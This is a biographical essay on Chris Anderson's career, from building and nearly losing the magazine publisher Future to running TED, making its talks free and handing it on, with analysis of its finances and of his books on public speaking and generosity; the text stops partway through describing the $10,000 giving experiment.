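# Chris Anderson: from magazine publisher to head of TED

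## Building, selling and nearly losing a magazine company

Chris Anderson (born 1957) is a British-American journalist and publisher who ran TED for about 25 years. TED began in 1984 as a conference on technology, entertainment and design, and under Anderson it became a non-profit media organisation that publishes its talks free online. A TED Talk usually lasts 18 minutes or less. As curator, Anderson chose the speakers, shaped the programme and hosted on stage. Before TED, he spent 16 years on Future, a magazine company that made him rich twice and nearly failed in 2001.

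A different Chris Anderson edited *Wired*, coined the phrase "the long tail" and wrote the book *Free*. He was working for the magazine group Condé Nast when he gave the interview that the design museum Cooper Hewitt later posted. The two men are easy to confuse because both came out of magazines and became known for things that were free online.

### From newspapers to a magazine of his own

Anderson's parents were medical missionaries, and his father was an eye surgeon. According to the biography on TED's website, he was born in a remote village in Pakistan and spent his early years there and in India and Afghanistan. He went to an American school in the Himalayas, a boarding school in Bath, and then Oxford, where he switched from physics to philosophy, politics and economics and graduated in 1978. He trained as a journalist and worked for newspapers and radio, including two years in the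 Seychelles producing a world news service. At the *South Wales Echo* he covered a story about computer chess, which gave him the idea for his first magazine, according to The Independent's *Second fortune for Future Network publishing tycoon*.

By 1984 he was back in Britain and hooked on home computers. He became editor of *Personal Computer Games*, a job he "kind of bluffed" his way into, he says in *Retro Future*, Out of Print Archive's history of Future's first 25 years. After a year of commuting from Somerset to London, he moved to Newsfield, a Ludlow publisher, to launch *Zzap!64*, a games magazine for the Commodore 64. The deal included an office near his home. Three months after the launch, Newsfield decided to move the magazine to Ludlow. Anderson protested, and Newsfield fired him. He told Nicholas (1999), in *Profile*, that he drove down the motorway singing at the top of his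 voice.

Anderson already had his next magazine in mind. He thought the CPC464, a home computer released by the British electronics firm Amstrad, needed a decent magazine. He took some home-made spreadsheets to his local bank manager, who was more used to dealing with farmers, and presented three scenarios for a title called *Amstrad Action*. In the worst, "the death one", he would lose his house. According to newspapers in 1999, the bank lent him £15,000. TED's biography gives $25,000, then worth about £19,000, and other accounts give £10,000.

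The sum was small on any of these figures, and it covered the printing of only two issues. He reckoned that if the magazine failed, he would know before he had to print the third issue and could close the business in time to keep the house. Amstrad first refused to let him use its name, and on the same day he heard that Newsfield was launching a direct competitor. After a long and loud phone call, Amstrad gave way, provided he called the magazine unofficial.

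Anderson has given two accounts of what happened next. He told Nicholas that a few months after the launch he noticed sales were below even the death scenario, and he bet the company on a hunch that free software on the cover would save it. In the later account, in *Retro Future*, he had no idea how bad things were because the distributor's early estimates were too high. The games company Ocean happened to donate a couple of games, and "had we known the true situation, issue three would never have been published." The later account is less flattering to him, which is a reason to believe it. It also fits the company's finances better, since a company with cash for two issues did not have months to study its figures. Either way, issue three came out with a cassette on the front and sales doubled. According to Nicholas, Anderson also doubled the cover price, which would have quadrupled the takings.

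The trick worked because games for home computers came on cassettes that cost several pounds in the shops but very little to copy. A reader could see the magazine as a cheap way to buy games, with the articles thrown in. The trick suited a specialist magazine far better than a general one, because an Amstrad tape would not run on a Commodore and a magazine for all computer owners would have given most of its readers a tape they couldn't use. A specialist magazine also suited advertisers, since every reader of *Amstrad Action* could use what they were selling. Some advertisers paid Anderson in software instead of cash, and he sold it to readers through the magazine.

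Anderson gave much of the credit to luck. Readers were gradually moving from general magazines to specialist ones, which Future happened to publish. He also hired hobbyists to write for hobbyists, and they kept bringing him ideas for new magazines.

### Did Future double every year?

The company launched *PC Plus* in 1986, and the following June it became the first British magazine with a disk on its cover. The company moved to Bath in 1987 and that October launched *ACE*, a magazine covering several kinds of games machine. The early Apple Macintoshes used to lay it out kept crashing, Anderson called the first issue "a complete dog", and the magazine nearly put the company out of business. After a thorough rework, *ACE* won a Magazine of the Year award, and in 1989 the rival publisher Emap bought it for just over £1m. Anderson, who thought the market was already moving away from *ACE*, spent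 the money on the rest of the business. Much of the magazine's staff moved straight to the new *Amiga Format*, whose sales rose sharply.

According to TED's biography of Anderson, Future doubled in size every year for seven years. *The first 10 years of TED talks*, a 2016 history from Flashes & Flames, makes the stronger claim that turnover, profit and staff all doubled every year.

Seven doublings multiply a company by 128. For staff that is believable: Future had about 300 people in June 1992, and 300 divided by 128 is two or three, roughly the number who started it. Sales might pass as well. They stood at £29.1m in the year to April 1992, and six doublings earlier that means about £450,000 in the company's first year, which is not absurd for one monthly magazine. Profit is another matter. When the media group Pearson bought Future in October 1994, Counsell (1994), in *Pearson pays pounds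 52m for Future*, set out the three latest years:

| Year to April | Sales | Pre-tax profit | Profit as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | £29.1m | £2.9m | 10.0% |
| 1993 | £41.8m | £2.3m | 5.5% |
| 1994 | £44.5m | £1.9m | 4.3% |

Counsell also reported that profits had dropped three years in a row, which means the 1991 figure was above £2.9m. So profit was already shrinking before the seven years were up, and by 1994 sales growth had slowed to 6 per cent. The claim may be a fair description of headcount in the early years, but it is wrong about profit.

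Pearson paid £52.5m in cash for Future, around 35 times earnings. The price surprised other publishers, and many of Future's 34 titles were losing readers. Pearson argued that the 1994 profit came after £2.1m of launch costs, which it expected to fall sharply. Without those costs, the profit would have been £4.0m and the price about 13 times that. But a computer magazine lasts only as long as the computer it covers. *Amstrad Action* closed in 1995, and a publisher in that business has to keep launching titles just to maintain its size.

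Pearson did fine. In late 1995 Future launched the official PlayStation magazine, which sold extremely well. By 1997 Pearson's consumer magazines, which by then included a French publisher, made £9.9m on sales of £81.5m.

### America, the buyback and the flotation

Anderson made between £30m and £40m from the sale. He later called it "a wrenching, terrible decision", taken to pay for expansion in America and on the internet. The American business had started a year earlier, in October 1993, when Future bought GP Publications, a company with 35 staff and four magazines. Anderson kept this business, renamed Imagine Media, when he sold the British company to Pearson, and he moved to the United States to build it up. He wanted to repeat what he had done in Bath, but found distribution much harder in America.

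Two of Imagine's creations matter for what followed. IGN, short for Imagine Games Network, was a website for video game players. *Business 2.0*, launched in July 1998, was a magazine about the new internet economy, pitched between *Forbes* and *Fortune* on one side and the technology industry's insider magazines on the other. Future's other magazines served hobbyists, who paid a lot for them, but *Business 2.0* relied on advertising.

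In 1998 Pearson put its consumer magazines up for sale as part of a £2bn clear-out. Anderson heard of it from an investment banker. He thought Pearson had missed Future's potential, and feared that a big publisher such as IPC would break Future up and move it to London. He had ten days to raise £100m with Future's chief executive, Greg Ingham, and the private equity firm Apax. The price was £142m, which Buyouts Insider's *Apax Looks to Future With Magazines Buyout* broke down into £125m in cash and an estimated £17m of later payments tied to profits. Apax held 90 per cent, and lenders supplied part of the money. Anderson returned as non-executive chairman.

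Fourteen months later the company floated in London as The Future Network plc, at 385p a share and a value of £578m. Anderson agreed with Nicholas that the buyback had been "a terrific bargain". It was, though comparing its £142m price with £578m overstates the gain, because the floated company also included Imagine Media and an Italian publisher bought that March. Anderson owned 25 per cent of the whole, probably because of Imagine, even though Apax had started with 90 per cent of the British part. Most of the £173m that investors put in went to the company, which planned to use it to pay off debt and make acquisitions. One of the banks running the flotation projected that operating profit would rise 55 per cent in 1999, 39 per cent in 2000 and 36 per cent in 2001.

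Profit did even better than that in 1999. Early in 2000 the shares reached 926p and the company was worth £1.3bn, according to The Independent's *Struggling Future Network sells flagship magazine for £26m*.

### The crash

Future Network's *Final Results* (2001) shows that the company had left itself no financial margin before the dotcom bust arrived, though Anderson's own account tends to blame the bust for the whole crash. The company's established magazines made £33.2m in 2000, slightly more than in 1999, but it lost £35.7m on websites and recent launches, including 34 new magazines that year. This left an operating loss of £2.5m, compared with a profit of £20.2m in 1999, instead of the projected 39 per cent rise.

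Future had planned to spend about as much as its magazines earned, and it needed a good final quarter, normally its strongest, but the quarter went badly. Sony's PlayStation 2 was late in Europe, and games magazines sell poorly while players wait for a new console. In October the company discovered that its French subsidiary had overstated newsstand sales for two years, so its forecasts were based on false numbers. Internet companies stopped advertising. Future then issued two profit warnings, and Ingham conceded that the growth plans had been "just too ambitious". Ingham ran the company day to day, but Anderson was its founder, its chairman and one of its largest shareholders, so it is hard to exempt him from that judgment.

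The advertising slump did its worst damage at *Business 2.0*. In 2000 the magazine carried 3,349 pages of advertising and made an operating profit of $15.0m (£9.9m), equal to about 30 per cent of what all Future's established magazines earned. That May it went from monthly to twice monthly, which raised its costs shortly before its advertisers began to disappear. It lost money in the first four months of 2001.

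Debt made Future's bad year dangerous. The company owed £68.9m net at the end of 2000 and had to renegotiate with its banks the following March. The banks were to receive warrants (rights to buy new shares) for up to 5 per cent of the company if it did not reduce the facility to £25m by the end of 2001.

The cuts had begun in February, when Future Network's *Future streamlines Operations* (2001) announced the loss of about 350 of 2,000 jobs and the closure or sale of 20 of 134 magazines. Anderson said he was "deeply disappointed". In a TED speech a year later, published by TED, he said the company had taken eight years to reach 350 employees and had laid off that many in a day. He put the final number of layoffs across his companies at 1,000. That total is about right, since by September Future had cut 39 per cent of its 2,000 staff, or about 780 people, and his other company, Snowball, shed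 about 300.

### What *Business 2.0* really fetched

In June 2001 Future agreed to sell *Business 2.0* to Time Inc.'s Fortune group. Flashes & Flames called the $68m price life-saving. It was four and a half times the magazine's profit for the previous year, and a good deal less than $68m reached the banks. The deductions are in Future Network's *Proposed sale of Business 2.0* (2001):

- The price was $68.0m.
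- Fees and other costs of the deal took $4.0m, leaving $64.0m.
- Management expected a tax bill of $15.6m, leaving $48.4m.
- Redundancy payments and empty offices would cost another $5.9m, leaving $42.5m.

If Imagine had no losses to set against the tax, the bill could rise to $24.6m and the third line would become $39.4m, which the newspapers reported as the net price. Future was also due a quarter of the magazine's revenues above $50m a year until 2006, but this was worth little unless advertising recovered.

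On the cautious estimate, the sale would cut net debt from £68.9m to £42.6m. That was well short of what the banks wanted, and trading was still poor. In September, as The Independent reported in *Future Network plans £33m rights issue as debts mount*, the company asked its shareholders for more money, offering them six new shares at 20p each for every five they held. Anderson gave up the chair and stayed on as a non-executive director. The rescue worked, and net debt was £7.8m at the end of the year, according to Future Network's *Final Results* (2002).

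### Snowball and IGN

The other source of Anderson's trouble was Snowball, which Imagine had spun off in 1999 to hold IGN and several other networks of websites. Anderson told the TED audience that he had owned 40 per cent of it, and that when it floated in March 2000 it was the last consumer web company to do so before the Nasdaq collapsed. According to IGN Entertainment's *Definitive Notice and Proxy Statement*, a shareholder document of 2003, Snowball raised about $69m in the flotation and hired rapidly because it expected strong growth. Many of its advertisers were newly funded internet companies, so when investors stopped funding them, Snowball lost those customers as well as its own hope of new capital. The shares opened at $198, reached $275 on the first day and fell to 90 cents in October 2001. The company cut 76 per cent of its workforce, dropped everything except IGN and took IGN's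 name.

Anderson often gets credit for the later sale of IGN, but he was a minority shareholder after its 2003 buyout. The private equity firm Great Hill Partners led the buyout that August at $12 a share, which valued all the shares at about $27m. Great Hill was to own 67.3 per cent of the buying company and Anderson 16.6 per cent, with two executives holding the rest. Great Hill Partners' *IGN and Great Hill complete going private transaction* (2003) confirmed that the firm held the majority and that Anderson remained a shareholder. IGN later became very valuable. Flashes & Flames says Anderson left Future "armed with IGN" and describes its $650m sale to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation as "his".

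Anderson did not control IGN when News Corporation agreed to buy it in 2005. His 16.6 per cent stake would have been worth about $108m at that price, but the true figure was probably lower. GameBanshee's *IGN and GameSpy Announce Merger Agreement* (2003) reports that IGN agreed to merge with GameSpy, another games company, in December 2003, little more than three months after the buyout, and such a merger normally reduces every shareholder's percentage. It was still a handsome return on a business whose auditors had twice doubted that it could survive.

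### A million dollars a day

In his best-known line about the crash, Anderson said his net worth fell "by about a million dollars a day, every day, for 18 months", which would total roughly $550m.

Flashes & Flames reported that the value of Anderson's Future shares fell from £300m to £6m. Future Network's *Notification of Substantial Interest in Shares* (2001) and a later announcement together show that he had pledged about 32.7 million Future shares to the bank Morgan Stanley as security for a loan. Those shares were worth £302m at the peak price of 926p and £6.5m at 20p, which roughly matches the reported figures. The reported fall of £294m is about $440m at about $1.50 to the pound.

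The loss on Snowball could account for the remaining $110m. At its opening price the company was worth very roughly $370m, based on the number of shares outstanding in 2002, and 40 per cent of that is nearly $150m. The two losses together come to about $590m. Future's shares peaked in February 2000, about 19 months before the 20p share offer in September 2001, so the line from the speech is surprisingly accurate about both the amount and the period.

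The £300m was paper wealth, though. Anderson had promised not to sell any Future shares for a year after the flotation, and the peak fell within that year, so he could not have turned it into cash. He could borrow against the shares, and Morgan Stanley made him a loan on 28 and 29 February 2000, almost at the top of the market. By the autumn of 2001 the loan stood at $6.8m, according to Future Network's *Result of Rights Issue*, and the shares securing it were worth perhaps $9.5m. In November Anderson sold 10.05 million of them at 20p, for about £2m. By then his charity, the Sapling Foundation, had bought TED, and he was leaving magazines to run it.

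## Taking over TED and giving its talks away

When Anderson took over TED, it was still a single conference that Richard Saul Wurman ran to his own taste. Wurman, an architect and graphic designer, had founded it with Harry Marks in 1984. According to TED's history, the first programme included a demonstration of the compact disc and a talk by the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot on mapping coastlines. The event lost money, and Wurman and Marks waited six years before trying again. From 1990 the conference met every year in Monterey, California, for invited guests. Anderson first attended in 1998, and Flashes & Flames quotes him as saying he felt he had "come home".

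### Buying TED from Future

Future bought TED in two steps. On 21 July 2000 its American subsidiary, Imagine Media, paid $8m for 49 per cent, with $6m in cash and the rest in Future shares. Imagine and the seller also signed a put and call option on the other 51 per cent, which let either side force the sale later. In July 2001 the option obliged Future to buy the remaining stake for another $6m in cash, while it was selling *Business 2.0* to pay its banks.

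Future paid $14m in total for TED. On 19 November 2001, three months after completing the second purchase, it agreed to sell all of TED to the Sapling Foundation for $6m, the price it had just paid for half. Future Network's *Proposed Disposal of TED Conferences LLC* (2001) converts this to £4.2m, so accounts that give £6m have probably mixed up the currencies. Voronoi, a data graphics site, says Anderson paid $14m, which is what Future had paid.

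Future estimated that the sale was worth $10.4m to it before legal fees, including the tax it would save by selling at a loss. American companies can set capital losses against capital gains, and Imagine had presumably just made a large gain on *Business 2.0*. The losses on TED and on a small stake in a web design company, which Sapling took in the same deal, would save about $4.4m in tax. Even so, Future recovered only about three-quarters of what it had spent.

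Future said it had bought TED when it published *Business 2.0*, and that the conference was no longer a core business without the magazine. It also needed the cash, and put all of it towards its debts. The 2001 conference had brought in only $3.3m, and Future Network's *Approach for TED Conferences LLC* (2001) warned that "recent events in the United States" might have made conferences riskier.

Anderson had a conflict of interest because he was a director of Future, the seller, and the only director of Sapling, the buyer. Future disclosed the conflict when it announced the approach, 12 days before it signed the deal, and said that neither Anderson nor his family was a beneficiary of Sapling. Future's board had to approve the sale, but the company understood that the listing rules did not require a shareholder meeting. Anderson resigned from the board when the deal was announced.

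Neither announcement mentions a rival bidder or an independent valuation, so it is hard to be sure Future got the best price. Still, $6m was nearly twice a year's revenue for a conference that was about to lose its founder. TED later became worth far more, but the gain belonged to a charity rather than to Anderson, who got the job he wanted.

### The speech of February 2002

Wurman ran his last TED in February 2002. According to the introduction in swissmiss' *Chris Anderson (TED): A vision for TED* (2008), many in the audience had lost most of their wealth in the crash and thought the conference would not survive a change of owner, and few had booked for 2003. Anderson had to persuade them to come back.

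He told them about his own losses, and then explained why he thought TED was worth saving. According to the transcript TED published, he argued that understanding anything important means knowing a little about everything around it. A neuroscientist, for example, can ask what causes happiness chemically, an evolutionary psychologist why it might have evolved, and a computer scientist whether an artificial brain would need something like it. Anderson said he knew of nowhere else where people could ask so many different questions about one thing.

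The first item in his plan was to "do nothing". He had given himself the title of custodian, and he promised to keep TED's values: "Truth, curiosity, diversity, no selling, no corporate bullshit, no bandwagoning, no platforms." He said about 25 speakers had already signed up for 2003. He announced only small changes. Attendees would get a parcel of one or two books every six weeks, and all of TED's proceeds would go to the causes Sapling supported.

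The meaning of that last promise changed over the years. Sapling had given more than $10m to outside organisations working on issues such as public health, poverty and biodiversity. It later stopped accepting proposals for outside grants, and TED said conference profits now went to its own programmes, such as its website and the TED Prize, which granted each winner a wish to change the world. Spreading ideas is a reasonable purpose for a charity, but an attendee in 2002 would probably have understood the promise differently.

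The 2003 conference went ahead. Putting the talks online, which Anderson had not mentioned in the speech, turned out to be a much bigger change than anything he had announced.

### Six talks on the internet

Online video became practical around 2005, and Anderson decided to try it with six talks, which TED published on 27 June 2006. "We didn't really think it would work," he told the head of the Boston Consulting Group in the interview *TED's Chris Anderson on the Power of Ideas and Openness*. But within days TED was getting emails from people who had cried at their computers. The talks had passed a million views by September, and in 2007 TED rebuilt its website around them.

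Anderson says demand for the conference "skyrocketed" after TED began giving its talks away, despite the worry he described to The Chronicle of Philanthropy: "Who would come to a very expensive conference if the content was free?" He had an interest in saying so, but the prices support his claim. By 2016 the cheapest ordinary place at the main conference cost $8,500, and patrons paid $125,000 for a five-year membership. *TED Goes Corporate* (Entis, 2017) gave a range of $8,500 to $17,000.

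The free talks advertised the conference. Watching them at home didn't replace attending, because people who pay thousands of dollars to go are also paying to meet one another. The same approach would be a mistake for a publisher whose readers want only the articles.

TED's talks had 100 million views by 2009 and a billion by the autumn of 2012. Flashes & Flames put the total at almost 4 billion in June 2016, and Entis at 6.1 billion the following April. The last two figures imply more than 2 billion views in ten months, though TED's biography of Anderson gives about a billion a year. The totals probably count different platforms, and a view doesn't mean somebody watched to the end. But on any of these counts, the audience was far larger than the 1,200 or so people in the hall.

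### Who pays for it

TED's money comes from tickets, sponsors and donors. In 2015 it took in $66.2m and made a surplus of a few hundred thousand dollars, according to Entis. Sponsors supplied about 40 per cent and donors 35 per cent, which leaves at most a quarter, or about $16.5m, for tickets. Anderson said in 2016 that TED cost "a little over $50m" a year to run, but the 2015 accounts imply costs of about $66m, so he may have been leaving something out.

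Sponsorship has made the promises of 2002 harder to keep. From 2013 a unit called the TED Institute prepared one-day conferences for companies, charging $1.5m or more for each. Clients such as IBM could suggest topics and speakers, but TED had the final say. The videos went on a branded part of TED's website, and the best also appeared on the main page. Anderson told Entis that if TED had to choose between the money and its search for ideas, "we wouldn't take the money". That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile "no selling" with a conference that a company buys for its own staff and publicity. The sums were modest, at about $5m in 2015.

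Ordinary advertising brings in somewhat more. Siviq's *Ted Foundation Inc* reproduces a tax return showing that TED took in $8.1m from advertising in 2022, about a tenth of its revenue, but lost $2.2m on it after costs. A charity must pay tax on such profits, so it has good reason to charge as many costs against them as it can.

Sapling owned TED until 2019, when a new charity, the TED Foundation, took over. The foundation's later accounts are in ProPublica's *Ted Foundation Inc* and Grantable's *Ted Foundation Inc*:

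| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $71.9m | $65.4m | +$6.5m |
| 2021 | $86.5m | $88.0m | −$1.5m |
| 2022 | $82.8m | $97.8m | −$15.0m |
| 2023 | $101.2m | $98.3m | +$3.0m |
| 2024 | $113.2m | $96.1m | +$17.1m |
| 2025 | $91.2m | $109.6m | −$18.4m |

Over the six years TED spent about $8m more than it received. It had $80.1m of assets at the end of 2025, so that shortfall isn't alarming, though another couple of years like 2025 would be. TED has also come to rely more on gifts, which rose from 38 per cent of revenue in 2020 to 46 per cent in 2023. Three funders gave two-thirds of the $116.2m in grants that Grantable traced between 2019 and 2024. Anderson has taken no salary as the foundation's president.

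### Giving away the name as well

In 2009 Anderson also began letting others use TED's name for free. Anyone could apply for a licence to hold a local event in the same style, called TEDx, provided they followed some rules. Wenk (2026), in *TEDNext conference in Atlanta canceled*, reports more than 4,000 such events a year. TED could never have paid for that many itself, but volunteers find the speakers and the hall, and some risk their own money.

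TEDx meant giving up control over what appears under the TED name. TED posted the 2,000th of its own talks in June 2015. At roughly that time the TEDx archive held 60,000, about 30 times as many, all chosen by local organisers. A viewer who finds a TEDx talk online may not notice that it isn't one of TED's own. Anderson concedes that "a few embarrassing things happen here and there", but points out that TEDx also supplies many of TED's best talks. TED can promote the good ones, so TEDx works as an enormous audition that costs it very little.

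TED-Ed, which TED launched in March 2012, makes free short animated lessons for teachers and students. The Audacious Project looks for ambitious charitable projects and brings donors together to fund them. TED (2025) says the initiative has "helped catalyze" $6.6bn, about 70 times TED's revenue for 2025. The money goes to the projects. Some of the donors would surely have given it to good causes anyway, so the true effect must be smaller, but even a tenth of the total would equal several years of TED's own spending.

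### Too simple, and too cautious

The best-known attack on TED was a TEDx talk given in San Diego in December 2013 by Benjamin Bratton, a design theorist at the University of California, San Diego. He asked why so few of the bright futures described in TED Talks ever come about. He described an astrophysicist who lost a potential donor because his presentation wasn't inspiring enough, and he called TED "middlebrow megachurch infotainment". Bratton complained that the format rewards a moving story and a neat solution, so the audience leaves feeling that something has been solved when the hard part hasn't begun. He didn't object to experts explaining their work plainly. The Guardian published his text as *We Need to Talk About TED*.

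Anderson replied in the same newspaper the next month, arguing that making an idea accessible doesn't mean dumbing it down. That is true, but Bratton had largely granted it. Anderson went further in the BCG interview, saying a speaker can implant the "full pattern" of a complex idea in 1,200 minds in 18 minutes. This seems too strong. Eighteen minutes is enough to explain an idea and make people care about it, but it leaves little time for the evidence against it, and listeners who hear only the case in favour can't judge whether the idea is good. Bratton's larger claim, that TED makes people less likely to do the hard work, is harder to accept. He offered no evidence for it, and many viewers would otherwise never have come across the subject.

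The second dispute was about which ideas TED is willing to support. In April 2023 the American writer Coleman Hughes gave a talk at TED's main conference in favour of colour blindness, by which he meant treating people without regard to race, in private life and in public policy. Some of TED's staff objected. Hughes wrote that September in The Free Press, in *Why Is TED Scared of Color Blindness?*, that TED had wanted to release the talk with a debate attached, that he had refused, and that they had compromised on publishing a debate separately. The talk came out in July and drew far fewer views than others from around the same time, which Hughes blamed on a lack of promotion.

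Anderson replied publicly that the talk had hurt and offended many people, and that he hoped each side could learn from the other. TED published the talk, so "censorship" is the wrong word. But TED had invited Hughes knowing his views, and it doesn't normally ask speakers to accept a debate as part of the release. If hurt feelings determine how TED releases a talk, speakers on contentious subjects will face conditions that others don't, which is hard to reconcile with the 2002 promise of truth and curiosity. Duncan Davidson, TED's main-stage photographer from 2009 to 2016, thought the problem was wider. In *The future of TED*, a post on his website, he wrote that TED had become "a bit too cautious of offending someone on either side".

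### Finding a successor

In February 2025 Anderson announced that he wanted to hand TED over to someone new. The invitation was open, and the description of his video *A bold new chapter for TED* includes the lines "It could be anyone. Maybe you?" According to Semafor's *TED talks leader seeks new owner for conference group* (2025), TED had to stay nonpartisan and its talks had to stay free to watch, but the new owner could otherwise do as it liked. Anderson hoped for a university or a philanthropic organisation.

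TED consulted close to 100 organisations, investors and individuals, and some offered to buy it outright. In a post called *TED's New Chapter Begins*, quoted in Good Good Good's *TED announces new leadership* (2025), Anderson wrote that TED had "seriously considered for-profit joint ventures" but concluded that its non-profit status "must endure" and that it should stay free of "external commercial control". Anderson had reason to be wary, having watched shareholders and banks take control of Future's fate.

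On 15 October 2025 TED named Sal Khan its vision steward, a new role in which he sits on the board and guides TED's long-term direction. Khan founded Khan Academy, a free online learning charity with more than 170 million registered users, and kept his full-time job there. Logan McClure Davda, who had first joined TED in 2008 and co-founded its fellowship programme, became chief executive. She replaced Jay Herratti, who joined the board.

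This was a cautious result for a search open to anyone in the world. TED kept its legal form, promoted an insider and brought in a past speaker part-time, while both departing leaders stayed on the board. Davidson was relieved, though he noted that others in TED's community were underwhelmed. The arrangement protects what Anderson built, but it may make it harder for Khan to change much.

Anderson was due to "pass the torch" at TED2026 in Vancouver, and the handover appears to have gone to plan. Davda was already chief executive by March. On the conference's final day, 17 April 2026, Anderson and Khan hosted a session with Helen Walters, TED's head of media and curation (TED, *Au revoir*, 2026). In October, TED's *AI is changing how we teach and learn* (2026) named Khan as vision steward in its plans for the next conference.

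Although the succession was cautious, TED has since changed a good deal. It announced a higher-education venture, the Khan TED Institute, at TED2026, and it is moving its main conference to San Diego in March 2027. In November 2026 it cancelled TEDNext, a smaller conference in Atlanta. Walters told Wenk this was because TED had to decide where to focus its resources. Anderson remains on the board, and TED described him as its chair in March 2026. His remaining duties are to help with the programme, look after TED's community and raise money.

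## Two books: how to speak and how to give

While he ran TED, Anderson wrote two books of advice. *TED Talks: The Official TED Guide to Public Speaking* (2016) explains how to give a talk, drawing on the hundreds he had watched as TED's host. *Infectious Generosity* (2024) argues that people should give more, and that the internet can make giving spread. It draws partly on an experiment in which 200 strangers received $10,000 each.

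### Building an idea in someone else's head

Anderson thinks having something worth saying matters much more for a speaker than confidence or a fine voice. The speaker's job is to rebuild an idea in the listeners' minds, and listeners can only assemble it from concepts they already hold. So the speaker has to start with what listeners know and care about, then add the new pieces one at a time. In one of his examples, the biochemist Jennifer Doudna compared the gene-editing technique CRISPR to a word processor for DNA, so anyone who had cut and pasted text already understood most of the idea.

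The method starts with a throughline, his term for the one theme that connects everything in the talk. The speaker should be able to state it in 15 words or fewer, and should cut anything unrelated to it. People who try to fit their whole career into 18 minutes have no time to explain any of it.

He then offers five tools for developing the theme, though few talks need them all. The speaker can connect with the audience through eye contact, humour or an admission of weakness, tell a story, or explain something by raising a question and answering it with metaphors and examples. The fourth tool, persuasion, takes more work because listeners may have to give up a belief before they can accept a new one. The last is revelation, which means showing people something remarkable, such as an invention or a set of pictures.

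Anderson accepts either a script or notes. In *How to Give a Killer Presentation*, his 2013 article for the Harvard Business Review, he describes a "valley of awkwardness" where speakers have half-memorised a script and the audience can see them straining for the next line. He advises them to go back to notes or keep rehearsing until the words come without effort. TED starts work with its speakers six months or more ahead and wants the talk in its final form a month before the event. Jill Bolte Taylor, a brain researcher who described her own stroke, rehearsed dozens of times in front of people. Anderson admits that most presentations aren't worth that much trouble.

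A speaker has to win attention in the first minute, perhaps with a surprising fact or a hint of what is coming. People's memory of an experience depends heavily on how it ends, so the speaker shouldn't trail off into thanks and apologies about the time.

Anderson warns against four kinds of talk: the sales pitch, the ramble, the tour of the speaker's own organisation, and the inspirational performance by someone who copies the style of a moving talk but has little to say. TED's success probably produced many of these performances, and by warning against them he concedes part of Benjamin Bratton's complaint about the format.

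### Anderson marks his own speech

The book's most useful example is Anderson's February 2002 speech, in which he asked TED's audience to stay after its founder left. He says he cringes at it now. He was too nervous to stand, so he pulled a chair forward and sat. He wore a wrinkled white T-shirt and, by his own account, said "um" and "you know" far too often.

But he had prepared what he wanted to say. He was open about his business failure, and he broke the tension with a slightly rude joke. His argument that TED connects separate fields of knowledge fits easily within his 15-word limit. When he finished, Jeff Bezos, the head of Amazon, stood up to clap, and the rest of the audience followed. During the break, about 200 people booked for the next year's conference. Anderson thinks the speech worked, despite the delivery, because it gave people a reason to care about TED's future.

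This is plausible, but the audience was also unusually easy to persuade. Its members already paid to attend TED, and Anderson knew that some of them badly wanted it to survive. The speech is good evidence that an awkward speaker can succeed, but weaker evidence about which part of it persuaded the audience.

### Does the advice work?

The central claim has good support from psychology. In a 1972 experiment, John Bransford and Marcia Johnson gave people a vague passage about washing clothes that never named its subject. Those who learned the topic beforehand recalled about twice as much as those who learned it afterwards or not at all. So listeners need something to attach new information to, and they need it early. This also limits Anderson's advice to tease the audience at the start. A speaker can hold back the answer but should still name the subject.

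Research on delivery is more awkward for TED. In *Appearances can be deceiving* (2013), Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students a short video of a lecturer delivering the same script either fluently or haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember much more than those who saw the halting one, but both groups remembered about the same amount. Anderson can fairly take this as support for putting substance above polish. But it also means that people's sense of having learned something is a poor guide to whether they have, and a standing ovation or a high view count is much closer to a measure of that sense than of actual learning.

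It is also hard to know how much the method contributes to a good TED Talk, because TED chooses people who have done or survived something remarkable and then coaches them for months. In his 2013 article, Anderson says that coaching can remove a talk's faults but can't supply the story. Rehearsal couldn't give another speaker Taylor's material, since few people have studied brains for a living and then watched their own fail. A proper test would coach a random half of a group of similar speakers and compare what their audiences understood a week later. Until someone does that, selection looks like the larger part of TED's success. Anderson's warnings about what to avoid are better supported than his advice on what to do, because he has also watched carefully chosen speakers fail.

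### The case for infectious generosity

Anderson's second book, *Infectious Generosity*, addresses people's growing view of the internet as a "scary, inhuman mass of strangers ready to judge and exploit us", a phrase of his that Publishers Weekly quotes. He partly blames social media companies that depend on advertising, and he thinks generosity could reverse this.

His argument has three parts. First, a rich person would barely miss a sum that would change a poor person's life. Second, people who receive a gift, or watch someone else give one, often want to give too. Third, the internet lets millions of people see a kind act that once would have reached only a few, and lets anyone copy a digital gift at almost no cost. His main example is TED's free talks. Another, which Skeptic mentions, is a London barber who began cutting homeless people's hair for free and started a movement.

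Much of the giving he recommends needs no money. The book lists attention, bridging (talking to people on the other side of a divide), knowledge, connection, hospitality and what he calls enchantment, meaning art and other things that delight people. By this definition anyone can be generous, but the definition is very broad. It covers both hosting a dinner party and donating a malaria net, and the book's case for the dinner party is much weaker if the aim is to help the people who need it most.

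### Two hundred people and $2m

The experiment began in 2020, when a donor in the TED community wanted to give away $1m and learn something from it. Anderson called Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia who studies money and happiness. As the two recalled in TED's *How much happiness can 2 million USD buy?* (2024), the first plan was to give $10,000 each to 100 people. Dunn explained that two groups of 50 might be too small to show a difference reliably, and asked whether $2m was possible, which it was.

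That December Anderson tweeted an invitation to join a social experiment that would be "exciting, surprising, somewhat time-consuming, possibly stressful, but possibly also life-changing", according to GOOD. He didn't mention money, so nobody applied for the $10,000. When he told the chosen participants what they had won, some thought it was a scam, so he recorded a simple video to convince them it was real.

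*How spending decisions shape happiness in everyday life* (Stenlund, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists the recipients by country: 54 in the United States, 50 in Indonesia, 39 in Kenya, 25 in Britain, 12 each in Canada and Australia, and 8 in Brazil. TED picked these countries because recipients there don't pay tax on gifts. Everyone had to use Twitter and speak reasonable English. TED turned away people with a connection to it, and people who said that receiving $10,000 could put them in danger. Another 100 people received only a small fee for filling in the same surveys about their wellbeing.

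Recipients had three months, from February to May 2021, to spend all the money, and they couldn't save or invest it. Each month they described every purchase and rated how happy it made them. The researchers told half of them, chosen at random, to share their spending with family, friends and the public on Twitter. The other half had to keep their spending as private as possible, though they could tell a few people close to them.

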